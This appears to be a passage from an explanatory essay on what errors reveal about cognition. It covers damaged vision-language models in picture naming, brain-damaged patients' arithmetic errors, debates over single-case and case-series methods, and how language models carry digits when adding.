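| Category | Expected to match? | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Semantic | Yes | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Mixed | Yes | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
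| No response | Unclear | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Nonword like the target | Unclear | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Formal | No | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Neologism | No | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Six categories matched and two did not, and all the firm predictions were correct. Rarity does not explain the mismatch for formal errors, which were more than twice as common as semantic errors. Unstable results do not explain it either, since the order of the pictures was almost identical in different halves of the 50 runs.

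The boundary between the two groups is less sharp than "six of eight" suggests. The intervals for semantic and formal errors overlap, and finding one correlation significant and the other not does not prove that they differ. Yang and colleagues report a clear gap between the groups at every layer, but they calculated its uncertainty from the 50 random runs. These show that the model's behaviour is repeatable but don't test whether the gap would appear with other pictures. When they damaged only layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, the highest of 40 layers. Chance may have inflated it, but they accepted correlations between 0.21 and 0.27 as matches when they tested other models for correct answers.

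Similar correlations can also hide different failures. Patients and LLaVA shared a most common error on 117 of the 175 pictures, and in every case that error was giving no response. Some pictures, such as the stethoscope, may be hard for any system that has encountered the object or its name less often. A better comparison would control for word frequency and length.

The match for nonwords is another problem. In Dell's model, nonwords are the main sign of damage to phonological encoding, yet LLaVA matched the patients on them even though it supposedly lacks that step. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same pictures are difficult for the patients and LLaVA, but for different reasons. This is plausible, but the same explanation could apply to the semantic, mixed and unrelated errors. If so, those matches would not show that people and LLaVA share a process of lexical selection.

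The result also depended on the software. Yang and colleagues tested four smaller vision-language models with a second program for running and damaging them. All four matched the patients on correct answers, but each matched on only one or two of the eight categories. LLaVA did no better when they ran it with the second program. It mostly gave unrelated words, as did three of the four smaller models. Several other kinds of error almost disappeared in the smaller models, so there was little to correlate. These tests therefore did not reproduce the original finding, but they do not refute it.

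### Can a missing component show what people have?

The argument from LLaVA resembles an inference from a patient who has lost a module, except that LLaVA never had the module. It also lacks much else that people have, including a body and years of practice at speaking aloud. Any of these differences might explain why LLaVA and people make formal errors on different pictures. An ordinary ablation is better controlled because researchers compare the same network with and without a part.

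LLaVA may also have some information about sound, since English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation and a model trained on a lot of text can learn which words rhyme. Yang and colleagues reply that spelling fragments are not phonemes and that the model has no mechanism for assembling syllables. They also say the mismatch on formal errors confirms that the model's knowledge of spelling does not work like phonological encoding. But this mismatch was supposed to follow from the missing component, so it cannot also be independent evidence that the component is missing.

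Even if LLaVA has no information about sound, the comparison does not show that people produce words in two stages. A speaker who chose words in one step, weighing meaning and sound together, could also resemble LLaVA in errors that depend on meaning and differ from it in errors that depend on sound. The pattern would be evidence that people use information about sound, which saying "mat" for "cat" already suggests, but not that they use it in a separate step after choosing the word.

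As a more direct test, Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech to a vision-language model and checking whether the model's formal errors begin to match those of patients. Adding an equally large component trained on something else would show whether any improvement came from information about sound or from the extra capacity. To test for stages, researchers could build one version that uses sound while choosing the word and another that uses it only afterwards, then compare how well each predicts the errors of new patients.

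## What did patients' arithmetic errors reveal about how people calculate?

Wrong answers in arithmetic are easier to interpret than wrong names for pictures, because researchers can work out exactly how a wrong number relates to the right one. Someone who says that 6 × 8 is 56 has given the answer to 7 × 8, and someone who says 14 has added instead of multiplying.

Acquired dyscalculia, also called acalculia, is difficulty with numbers or calculation caused by brain damage in someone who could manage them before. A patient who gets 43 × 17 wrong may have misread a digit, misremembered an arithmetic fact (a simple result, such as 3 × 7 = 21, that people retrieve from memory) or made a mistake in the written procedure, such as forgetting to carry. Other patients have lost their sense of quantity and misjudge which of two numbers is larger.

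The form of an error can help separate these faults. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, describes two patients, GOD and SMA, who could not read words after their strokes and also misread digits. Shown 2 × 3, such a patient might read it aloud as "two times five" and answer "ten". That is the correct answer to the misread problem, so the fault lay in reading, not multiplication. Both patients could do the same calculations perfectly when someone read the problems out.

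### The parts of calculation

In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described DRC, a physician with damage towards the back of the left hemisphere. DRC read and wrote numbers normally, quickly judged which of two numbers was larger, and could estimate the height of the average Englishwoman (McCloskey, 1992, *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*). But he was slow at sums as simple as 5 + 7 and sometimes got them wrong. He said that he often knew the approximate answer but not the exact one, and that he could work out 8 + 4 by counting up from 8. He did well when he had unlimited time, and he gave sensible definitions of all four arithmetic operations.

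Warrington concluded that knowing arithmetic facts is separate from understanding the operations. DRC's case alone is weak evidence for this, because fast, exact recall may be easier to disrupt than the ability to say what addition is.

McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, compared patients with contrasting problems and proposed a functional model with two main parts. One part handles numbers as symbols. It separates understanding numbers from producing them, digits from number words, and choosing individual digits or words from arranging them. The other part calculates, with separate components for operation signs, arithmetic facts and procedures. The table gives some of the cases behind these divisions.

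| Impaired | Preserved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing numbers | Understanding numbers | For 4 + 5, the patient said "eight", wrote 5 and chose 9 from a list |
| Arranging digits | Choosing digits | The patient wrote "two hundred forty-two" as 20042 |
| Operation signs | Facts and procedures | The patient answered 8 to 3 × 5 and 18 to 6 + 3 |
| Facts | Procedures | MW took 9 × 3 to be 24 while multiplying 443 by 92, but did the other steps correctly |
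| Procedures | Facts | Patient 1373 recalled every product but did not shift the second row one column to the left |

MW and patient 1373 form a double dissociation between arithmetic facts and procedures. McCloskey and colleagues pointed out that 1373's columns were straight, though in the wrong place, and that he did long division correctly. Both observations count against a general spatial problem, which many researchers would have blamed for his errors.

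Patient HY read nearly 5,000 numerals aloud and got 14 per cent of them wrong. Over 90 per cent of his wrong words came from the same group as the right word, such as the teens ("thirteen" for 17) or the tens ("forty-nine" for 29). McCloskey explains this with a frame that specifies which kind of word goes in each position before the speaker retrieves the word. The frame is much like the one Garrett inferred from slips of the tongue, although the evidence here comes from brain damage.

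### Wrong answers from the right table

Researchers sort wrong answers to a multiplication problem by where the number could have come from. For 6 × 8, the main types are:

- an operand error, such as 56, which answers another problem containing 6 or 8 (the two numbers in a problem are its operands)
- a table error, such as 45, which is in the multiplication table but answers a problem with neither number
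- an operation error, such as 14, which is the answer to 6 + 8
- a non-table error, such as 47, which is not in the table at all.

MW, a patient with a doctorate in social work, made 106 errors on multiplication problems with numbers from 1 to 10. Of his wrong answers, 97 appear elsewhere in the 10-by-10 multiplication table, and 85 per cent of the 106 were multiples of a number in the problem. Chance is unlikely to explain either figure. Only 42 of the numbers from 1 to 100 appear in the table, and for 6 × 8, for example, only 17 of the 41 wrong numbers in the table are in the rows for 6 and 8.

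MW's errors suggest that he was retrieving the wrong fact from an organised memory. His wrong answers were often multiples of one of the numbers he was multiplying, and slips in saying or writing the right answer wouldn't explain that pattern. He also accepted 7 × 8 = 49 when he only had to judge whether it was right. He still understood multiplication well enough to get round the problem. When he couldn't remember 7 × 7, he subtracted 7 × 3 from 7 × 10.

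The errors of PS, a financial planner who had had a stroke, revealed more about how that memory is organised. She answered 451 of 2,300 single-digit problems wrongly, and most of her errors on problems without zeros were operand errors, in which the answer is correct for a problem that shares one of the two numbers. In 172 of 182 operand errors, the other number was within two of the correct one, as when 7 × 8 gets the answer to 6 × 8. A number chosen at random from 1 to 9 would be that close at most half the time. Healthy people make the same kind of error, so the damage probably exposed a normal feature of memory rather than creating a new one.

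One theory held that people find an answer by searching along the rows and columns of a mental table. The patient PS got 8 × 8 wrong 61 per cent of the time but never missed 8 × 9 or 9 × 8. If the search along row 8 had failed, she should have missed 8 × 9, and if the search down column 8 had failed, she should have missed 9 × 8. The theory could still fit these results if the search succeeded but the answer in that one cell was hard to read. However, if any cell could fail for its own reasons, the table would no longer explain the errors.

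The psychologist Mark Ashcraft's network model fits better. It links each operand directly to every answer in its row of the multiplication table. 6 × 8 activates all the multiples of 6 and all the multiples of 8, and 48 is normally chosen because it receives activation from both. If damage weakens the links to 48, another multiple of 6 or 8 can be chosen instead, while the links for neighbouring problems may be unharmed. To explain why the wrong answer is usually a near neighbour of the correct one, the model needs a further assumption, such as that seeing a 6 also partly activates 5 and 7.

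### A rule for zero

Problems with zero followed a different pattern. Of nine patients McCloskey and his colleagues tested extensively, seven were uniformly good or uniformly bad at the 18 problems multiplying zero by another single digit. Three of them got every one wrong. The wrong answer was consistently the other number, as in 0 × 6 = 6.

The patient PS supplied the best evidence. In the first nine rounds of testing, she got 98 per cent of the problems involving multiplication by zero wrong. She then improved abruptly, getting 95 per cent right in the other 14 rounds. Scott Sokol, McCloskey and two colleagues concluded in 1991 that she had regained access to a single stored rule, that any number times zero is zero. Eighteen separate facts would be unlikely to all return between one round and the next, even if they might conceivably fail together because they lay close together in the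 brain. An average over all 23 rounds would have hidden the change, because it gives an error rate of around 40 per cent for most of these problems.

PS may have been using the wrong rule in those early rounds rather than lacking one. Adding zero leaves a number unchanged, and someone who applied that rule to multiplication would make exactly her errors. They would also get 0 × 0 right, which none of the patients ever missed.

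Two further patients complicate the idea of one rule. FW failed when zero came second but not when it came first, and JB did the reverse. McCloskey suggests that some people may have a separate rule for each order. The rule also seems to be separate from written procedures. Patient GE got every single-digit zero problem wrong but handled 93 per cent of the zeros in longer multiplications correctly by writing one zero for the whole line, a shortcut that depends on the rule GE had lost.

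### Words and quantities

In 1997 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen reported a different double dissociation, between recalling memorised facts and working with quantities. BOO, who had damage deep in the left hemisphere, had trouble with memorised facts such as 3 × 3, and also with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions. MAR, whose damage was in the parietal lobe, still knew facts such as 3 × 3 but got 75 per cent of simple subtractions wrong, including 6 − 3 = 7. MAR also chose the wrong number as the larger 16 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, and made errors on 78 per cent of questions about which number lies halfway between two others. Yet MAR could usually find the midpoint between two letters, months or musical notes.

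Dehaene and Cohen interpreted these cases with their triple-code model, in which the brain represents numbers as strings of digits, as words and as quantities. In this model, people can solve a simple problem by two methods. The first is to turn the problem into words and complete the phrase from memory, as in "three times three, nine", which works for multiplication and familiar additions. The second is to convert the numbers into quantities and manipulate those, which people mostly need for subtraction because they rarely learn subtraction tables. On this interpretation, BOO had lost the first method and MAR the second.

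BOO's trouble with rhymes and prayers fits the idea that multiplication facts are verbal sequences. But this evidence is an association between deficits, so it is as open to doubt as Gerstmann syndrome, which MAR had.

Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues tested the model more widely by giving the same tasks to two new patients and 31 healthy people (*Approximate quantities and exact number words*, 2003). BRI, a former secretary with a progressive language disorder, got 78 per cent of multiplications and 17 per cent of subtractions wrong. The healthy group also made more errors in multiplication (4.3 per cent) than in subtraction (2.2 per cent), so BRI's results alone might have shown only that multiplication is harder. But LEC, a retired midwife with a parietal haemorrhage, did worse at subtraction than at multiplication, so difficulty cannot explain both patients' errors.

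In about 25 of her 42 wrong multiplications, BRI gave the sum instead of the product, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. She may have confused the operations or fallen back on an easier one, so these errors are weak evidence that she had forgotten the multiplication facts. But even with those problems excluded, she missed about 17 of the remaining 29, or 59 per cent, a far higher error rate than in subtraction.

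The triple-code model also predicts which other problems should accompany each deficit. As predicted, BRI could still estimate answers and judge numbers of dots, while LEC was slow to estimate and had trouble comparing both digits and dots. The dot results are less convincing, because LEC also failed to recognise large letters made of smaller ones and described only isolated parts of a picture. A person who cannot see a display as a whole may misjudge the number of dots in it even if their sense of quantity is intact.

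### One code, several stores or different strategies?

McCloskey preferred a simpler account, in which people convert every number into the same abstract code before doing anything with it. The patient PS made errors at about the same rate whether she saw multiplication problems as digits, words or dots (12, 13 and 13 per cent wrong), and she tended to miss the same problems each time. This is good evidence that she used one store of multiplication facts for all three formats. However, it does not show that the facts were stored in an abstract code, because, as McCloskey acknowledges, PS might have turned every problem into words first.

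Another patient, RH, allowed a quantitative test. He translated numbers between digits, spoken words, written words and dots, which made 12 tasks. If he had to understand each number and then produce it again from a common code, and the two steps failed independently, his error rate should be

a + b − ab

where a is the chance of misunderstanding one format and b is the chance of an error in producing the other. The best estimates for reading digits aloud were 0.031 and 0.224, which predict 24.8 per cent errors, and RH made 25.5. The fit used eight estimates for 12 scores, but it could easily have failed. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tasks 500 times, the model missed at least one of them in 498 of the shuffles.

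The patients GOD and SMA are harder to explain with a single code. They misread about 90 per cent of pairs of two-digit numbers, yet pointed to the larger number in all 44 pairs. On McCloskey's model, they must have understood the digits to do this, and their correct answers to spoken problems show that they could produce number words, so they should have been able to read the numbers aloud. McCloskey had suggested that an earlier patient with similar results misread some numbers because he had trouble producing the words, which would not affect comparison, but GOD and SMA had no such trouble when they heard the problems. They also chose correctly when their misreading reversed the order, as when one of them read 78 and 76 as 78 and 79 but pointed to 78. Dehaene attributes this to the right hemisphere, which can recognise digits and their quantities but cannot name them.

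A third account, which McCloskey and colleagues had raised as a possibility in 1985, gives each operation its own store of facts. It easily explains why some patients lose only one operation. In 2001 Natasja van Harskamp and Lisa Cipolotti reported selective impairments of addition, subtraction and multiplication in different patients. A loss of addition alone is hard to explain with the triple-code model, because a person should be able to add by either route. But separate stores do not explain why people with aphasia so often have trouble with multiplication. Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, describe ATH, a woman with aphasia who did much better at addition and subtraction than at multiplication and division. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* reports the same pattern in another patient.

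That second patient had also lost the procedure for borrowing in longer subtractions. She took the smaller digit from the larger in every column, as children often do, which gives 26 for 52 − 38. Her case shows that a patient can keep the basic idea of an operation but lose one of its steps.

Differences in strategy are harder to exclude. Someone who has forgotten that 9 − 2 is 7 can count down two places, but there is no equally quick way to recover 7 × 8. A patient who had lost facts of both kinds could therefore seem to have lost only multiplication. Response times would help reveal the use of counting, as they help reveal letter-by-letter reading. A difference in strategy does not explain the case of MAR, who did badly on the problems that counting should have helped with.

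### Stimulation, scans and later patients

Surgeons can disrupt a small area of an awake patient's brain with a weak electric current and compare performance with and without it. In 1997 John Whalen, McCloskey and colleagues disrupted simple multiplication by stimulating a site in the left parietal lobe. In 2002 Hugues Duffau and colleagues found sites in one patient's left parietal lobe where stimulation disrupted only multiplication, only subtraction, or both. These disruptions are temporary, so reorganisation after an injury cannot explain them. The results support a difference between multiplication and subtraction, but not a simple division in which the parietal lobe handles quantities and other regions handle memorised facts.

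Brain scans show a similar overlap. Dehaene reports that part of the parietal lobe was active when healthy people compared, multiplied or subtracted numbers, but hardly active when they only named digits. The activity was mainly on the left for multiplication and on both sides for subtraction. People may think of quantities automatically even when recalling a fact, so activity during multiplication does not show that multiplication needs the region. In 2003 Dehaene and colleagues revised their model to give a nearby parietal area, the left angular gyrus, a role in verbal arithmetic. A German group reported in 2023 that stroke patients' trouble recalling multiplication facts was associated with damaged connections between the temporal and parietal lobes, which suggests that recall depends on a network rather than a single storage site.

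The distinction between recalling arithmetic facts and carrying out procedures has held up best, because some patients had trouble with facts but not procedures, others showed the reverse, and errors like MW's point to one component. Researchers still generally think people recall the answers to small multiplications, probably in words, and work out harder subtractions using quantities. The evidence that each operation has its own store of facts is weaker, since losing only subtraction or multiplication could reflect how a person solves those problems rather than where the facts are stored.

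## Has inference from brain-damaged patients reached its limits?

In arithmetic, as in much of cognitive neuropsychology, patients gave good evidence for a broad division, but further cases did not settle the finer ones. In 2004 the psychologist Trevor Harley questioned the assumptions behind studies of single patients and was mostly pessimistic about the field's future. Some journals that used to publish such studies now refuse them. Even *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For*, a seminar abstract from Caramazza's laboratory at Harvard, mentions significant insights but concedes that "progress has been slow".

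### The case against diagrams and rare patients

Mark Seidenberg objected in 1988 that box-and-arrow diagrams leave out the mechanism. Suppose a diagram has a box for the meanings of words and an arrow to a box for their sounds. It predicts that a patient with damage to that connection will have trouble naming pictures. But it gives no reason to expect the patient to call a cat a "dog" rather than say a nonword or nothing, and it doesn't predict how the errors will change as the damage gets worse. A researcher can add an assumption to explain each patient's errors after seeing them, which makes the diagram hard to refute.

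In *Reconnecting Cognitive Neuropsychology*, a reply to Harley, Lambon Ralph (2004) asked whether every dissociation would still need its own box if researchers knew how the boxes worked. Farah and McClelland's network had lost its knowledge of living things without having a box for them. Harley worried that such models are flexible enough to fit any result. Lambon Ralph answered that anyone who has struggled to build one knows otherwise, and that other critics complain that the models fail to fit some results. Both criticisms can be fair, however, because a model may fit some results too easily and others not at all.

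In 2009 Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut criticised researchers for studying patients one at a time, prizing dissociations, and explaining them with shallow diagrams. Researchers who look for rare, pure dissociations pass over most patients, whose deficits are mixed and vary in degree. They also neglect associations, which should occur whenever damage affects a component used in more than one task. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies*, point out that even the dual-route model of reading predicts such associations. In that model, people use the same store of spellings to read "pint" aloud and to judge whether a string of letters is a word, so damage to the store should impair both.

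McGeer objects to the idea that behavioural evidence is enough. Coltheart had argued that researchers must work out what the modules are before looking for them in the brain. McGeer finds this order hard to defend, because if psychologists would give up a theory that the brain could not carry out, then facts about the brain are evidence about the theory, and there is no obvious reason to ignore them until the end. She adds that different systems can behave alike, as with Simon's two clocks, which both keep time. Her argument makes evidence from the brain relevant but not always necessary, since KF's scores were enough to cast doubt on the old model of memory without a scan.

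### What one patient can refute

In 2010, Coltheart replied to Patterson and Plaut that learning about the brain had never been the main aim of cognitive neuropsychology. This fairly answers the complaint that the field has taught us little about the brain, but it does not answer Seidenberg, because a theory of the mind also needs a mechanism.

Caramazza and Coltheart had given a better answer in 2006, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*. They argued that any theory of a complex ability must have components and connections, even if its proponents object to diagrams. They also recommended turning a theory into a computer program, because this reveals gaps in the theory and shows whether it can do the task. Coltheart and his colleagues had already done this with the dual-route model. By then the debate about reading was largely over rival programs, and both sides accepted that a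 diagram alone was not enough.

Caramazza and Coltheart defended single cases by comparing patients to snowflakes. A theory of snowflakes might allow crystals with three, six or 12 sides but not five, and one five-sided crystal would refute it. In the same way, one patient can refute a theory by doing something that it rules out. They also argued that two patients will hardly ever have the same damage. If a system has n components and m connections, and an injury can spare or impair each of them separately, the number of possible patterns is

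2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

With ten components and ten connections, there are more than a million patterns.

The calculation exaggerates how unusual patients are, because injuries tend to damage neighbouring parts together, so some patterns recur. A second patient also doesn't need to match the first in every respect. To confirm the findings from KF, researchers only needed other people with a poor span for spoken words and normal learning.

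Single patients can also suggest new components. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) describes MK, who sometimes named a picture of a bear as "beer". He had apparently retrieved the word's spelling and then pronounced it by rule. David Howard and Sue Franklin inferred that people have a route from stored spellings back to speech. One patient is weak evidence for a claim about everyone, but without such an odd error, researchers might never have looked for the route.

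It is hard to refute a theory with a patient because deficits come in degrees. One theory holds that WB's disorder, phonological dyslexia, results from a general problem with speech sounds. JH seemed to be a counterexample because he read nonwords poorly but did not have the expected trouble with sounds in other tasks. On one standard test, he read 58 per cent of the nonwords. Lambon Ralph and colleagues note that this equalled the best score in an earlier study of 12 patients, eight of whom scored below 33 per cent. JH may therefore have been a mild case whose problem with sounds was too slight to detect. Researchers could not tell without giving him the same full set of tests as the other 12.

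### Testing every patient on the same tasks

A case series avoids this problem by giving every patient the same tests and keeping each patient's scores separate. Researchers then try to explain the differences between patients. Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, distinguish this from a group study, which treats those differences as noise around an average.

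In 2006, Myrna Schwartz, Gary Dell and colleagues published a study of 94 people with aphasia that shows what this adds. In Dell's model, a speaker first chooses a word and then its sounds, and an error like "mat" for "cat" can come from either step. Word choice respects grammatical class, so choosing the wrong word should produce another noun, but choosing a wrong sound could just as well produce "sat". The model predicts that more of these errors come from word choice when the connections between words and sounds are strong compared with those between meanings and words.

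The researchers estimated both connection strengths for each patient from the naming errors, then calculated what proportion of the similar-sounding errors were nouns. As predicted, the proportion was higher in patients whose word-sound connections were relatively strong. They had not used grammatical class to set the strengths, and the trend could be seen only by comparing patients.

The series also included patients who did not fit the model. Nine made almost nothing but semantic errors, whereas the model predicts that damage to word choice will also cause unrelated and similar-sounding errors. Further testing explained some of these cases; for instance, some patients had also lost part of their knowledge of meanings, which the model assumes is intact. Three remained unexplained, and Schwartz and Dell accept that they may count against the model's strong feedback from sounds to words.

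Researchers sometimes disagree about what to do with exceptions. *SD-Squared Revisited*, by Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, defends a study with 100 sets of reading scores from 51 people with semantic dementia. The patients' knowledge of meaning explained half the variance in their reading of irregular words, which is consistent with the triangle model. Three patients read much better than their knowledge of meaning predicted, and a report on any one of them alone might have seemed to refute the model. All three developed surface dyslexia as their dementia progressed. This fits the triangle model, but it does not exclude the dual-route explanation that the disease had spread.

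A case series can mislead if the way researchers select patients excludes possible counterexamples. The 12 people in the study of phonological dyslexia all had reading problems, and those who had more trouble with speech sounds tended to be worse at reading nonwords. The study concluded that the trouble with speech sounds caused the reading problem. But Nickels and colleagues point out that someone who had severe trouble with speech sounds but read well would never have entered the study.

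HB did as badly as many people with phonological dyslexia on tasks like removing the first sound from a spoken nonword, yet he read nonwords with normal speed and accuracy. Nickels and colleagues suggest that causation may even run in the opposite direction, because healthy people often picture a word's spelling when they manipulate its sounds. A patient who has lost the use of spelling could therefore fail both kinds of task. To test the original theory, researchers would have to recruit people for their sound problems, regardless of how well they read.

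### Mapping lesions in many patients

Lesion-symptom mapping adds brain scans to the case series. Researchers align the patients' scans and divide the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the scores of patients with and without damage there.

In 2009 Schwartz and colleagues used this method with 64 people who had aphasia after a stroke. They wanted to know whether some semantic errors arise after a speaker has the right meaning in mind. A patient who says "dog" for a picture of a cat may have lost some knowledge of cats, or may know what the picture shows and still choose the wrong word. The researchers measured comprehension and removed the part of each patient's error rate that comprehension could predict. Damage to one area, in the front part of the left temporal lobe, was still associated with semantic errors. A follow-up study found that neither the size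 of the lesion nor the number of sound errors explained the link.

The result supports a separate step of lexical selection without fitting a naming model to the patients. However, if the comprehension tests missed mild losses of meaning, the corrected scores would still include errors due to those losses. Nickels and colleagues add that a single exception can limit what such a map establishes. Damage to the area is not necessary for these errors if one patient makes them without it, and it is not sufficient if another patient has the damage but does not make the errors.

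Blood vessels cause a less obvious problem. A stroke damages the tissue that a blocked artery supplies, so some areas nearly always suffer damage together. Suppose that damage to either area A or area B causes a deficit, that area C has nothing to do with it, and that the arteries are arranged so that a stroke in A or B always reaches C. A study of 100 patients might find this:

| Number of patients | Area A | Area B | Area C | Deficit? |
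|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Damaged | Intact | Damaged | Yes |
| 20 | Intact | Damaged | Damaged | Yes |
| 60 | Intact | Intact | Intact | No |

All 20 patients with damage to A have the deficit, but so do 20 of the 80 without damage there. All 40 patients with damage to C have the deficit, and none of the other 60 do. The map would therefore show the strongest association at C, the one area that does not matter. Adding more patients of the same kinds would only make the mistake look more certain, and controlling for lesion size would not help if the other 60 had equally large lesions elsewhere.

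In 2014 Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues examined the lesions of 581 patients and concluded that biases of this kind had probably displaced the areas that earlier studies identified. They found that analysing the whole pattern of damage at once can give better results. But even this approach needs some patients whose lesions break the usual pattern. In the example, a few people with damage to C alone and no deficit would reveal the error, so unusual patients remain valuable in large samples.

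Knowing where the damage is can also change a theory of the mind. Some people with semantic dementia are much worse at naming things than others who have lost as much knowledge of meaning. The traditional explanation would be a second impairment, somewhere between meaning and speech. Lambon Ralph describes a 2001 study in which he and his colleagues found that naming was worst in patients whose temporal lobes had shrunk mainly on the left. When they built this left-right difference into a model of naming, damage to a single semantic system was enough to explain the results. This case supports McGeer's argument, because scans gave researchers a reason to leave out a component that the behaviour seemed to require.

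### Which conclusions lasted?

Some conclusions from single patients have held up. LB, an Italian patient with a spelling disorder, often put letters in the wrong order or replaced one with another. In 1990 Caramazza and Gabriele Miceli reported that his consonants changed places only with consonants and his vowels only with vowels. They inferred that the memory used to hold a spelling during writing stores whether each letter is a consonant or a vowel, as well as its identity and position. According to Caramazza and Coltheart, later research has widely confirmed this. The finding, which is more detailed than most diagrams, came from the form of the errors, not from a dissociation between tasks.

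Researchers abandoned other proposals when they found patients who did not fit them. In 1976 Caramazza and Edgar Zurif concluded from their study of patients that Broca's aphasia came from damage to a single system for grammar, which people use both to build sentences and to understand them. But researchers soon found patients who had trouble with grammar only when speaking and others who had trouble only when listening. They then found different problems in speaking as well, because some patients had difficulty with small grammatical words but not with word endings, and others showed the reverse.

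The separation of reading from face recognition has a more mixed history. Some patients read letter by letter but still speak and write normally. Others cannot recognise faces, sometimes even those of close relatives. Brain scans of healthy people later revealed the visual word form area on the left side of the brain and an area that responds strongly to faces, mainly on the right. Each group's damage typically overlaps the corresponding area. The scans therefore supported the patient evidence that reading and face recognition depend on at least partly different tissue.

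However, Plaut and Behrmann argue in *Complementary neural representations for faces and words* that the separation is a matter of degree. The word area also responds to pictures of objects, and the face area to houses and cars. Two patients with impaired face recognition, SM and RN, also read slowly. Each extra letter in a word added 104 milliseconds to SM's reading time and 241 to RN's, compared with about 10 in healthy readers.

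The slow reading is an association, so it could have occurred simply because the injuries also damaged tissue used for reading. The scans are independent evidence of overlap, but an area can respond to something without being needed to recognise it. Concluding that the two abilities are partly separate is therefore safer than assigning each its own module.

Researchers now also use evidence from patients as a standard for testing models. To test their damaged vision-language model, Yang and colleagues needed naming responses from many patients, not one pure case. Schwartz and Dell had already warned that only a few institutions had the resources for a large case series, and had urged researchers to share patients, tests and data.

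### What still holds the field back?

Working models have largely answered Seidenberg's objection for reading and naming, but they have not ended the disputes. In the dispute over reading, researchers lack evidence of how much each patient relied on meaning before the illness, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues acknowledge that they have none for their three unexpectedly good readers. The main limit on inference in these areas is now that nearly all the evidence comes from after the injury.

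When a theory is still only a diagram, its lack of a mechanism is the more basic problem, because it is unclear how further patients should perform. Whether or not a theory has a mechanism, the demand for proof is a poor reason to stop using evidence from patients, since no other evidence about the mind could meet it. Shallice has argued that researchers should check single cases against larger series, and the reverse.

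One way to get the missing evidence is to give patients the same tests before and after brain surgery. Epilepsy or a slow-growing tumour may already have changed how their minds work, but researchers could at least measure which abilities they had before the operation, and how they read or calculated, instead of assuming it.

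## What do arithmetic errors reveal about how language models calculate?

A patient's wrong answer to a sum is often the best evidence researchers have of how the patient calculates. With a language model, a network that learns to continue text, they can also test the guess about mechanism that an error suggests, by recording and altering the network's internal activity.

The number of errors available to study depends on whether the model can use tools or write out its working. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short program, and made errors only when it didn't write one or miscopied the result.

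On shorter problems, the best newer models hardly need to write out their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models that had to answer immediately, with no written steps. The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and working out an expression with five to seven operations. The table shows five of the models.

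| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Five to seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating these scores as a ranking, because they could not control how each company ran its model. Writing out the steps raises accuracy further. Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would meet the crossover condition if they were patients, but inferring two modules from them would be a mistake, because they differ in design and training and there is no reason to assume that they share a functional architecture.

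The mechanisms described below come from smaller or older models that answered directly. GPT-5.5 may calculate differently.

### Carrying from left to right

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, which may contain one digit or several. They normally write the answer to a sum from left to right. People adding on paper start from the right, so they know whether to carry before they reach the next column. A model that answers directly, without writing out intermediate steps, has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written.

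Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of error accounted for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the answer begins as the sum would if one of the two numbers were shifted sideways. In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, as when it gives an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19.

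If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and 15 close carries, the formula gives about 74 per cent. Bie and colleagues checked where the first carrying error occurred in sums with 15 close carries. The results roughly fitted the formula, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

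Errors at 9 and 10 suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and goes wrong when the estimate is near a threshold. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Shape of Addition* by having Qwen3-4B, a small model, add three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they calculated a "carry potential", the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

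Suppose that the model's estimate of this potential includes random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If f is the fractional part of the true potential, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(f/σ) + Q((1 − f)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues found that a σ of about 0.05 fitted the errors best. At a potential of 1.51 the model should almost never go wrong. At 1.98 it should go wrong about 34 per cent of the time, because noise of only 0.02 takes the estimate to 2. The real errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the curve explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

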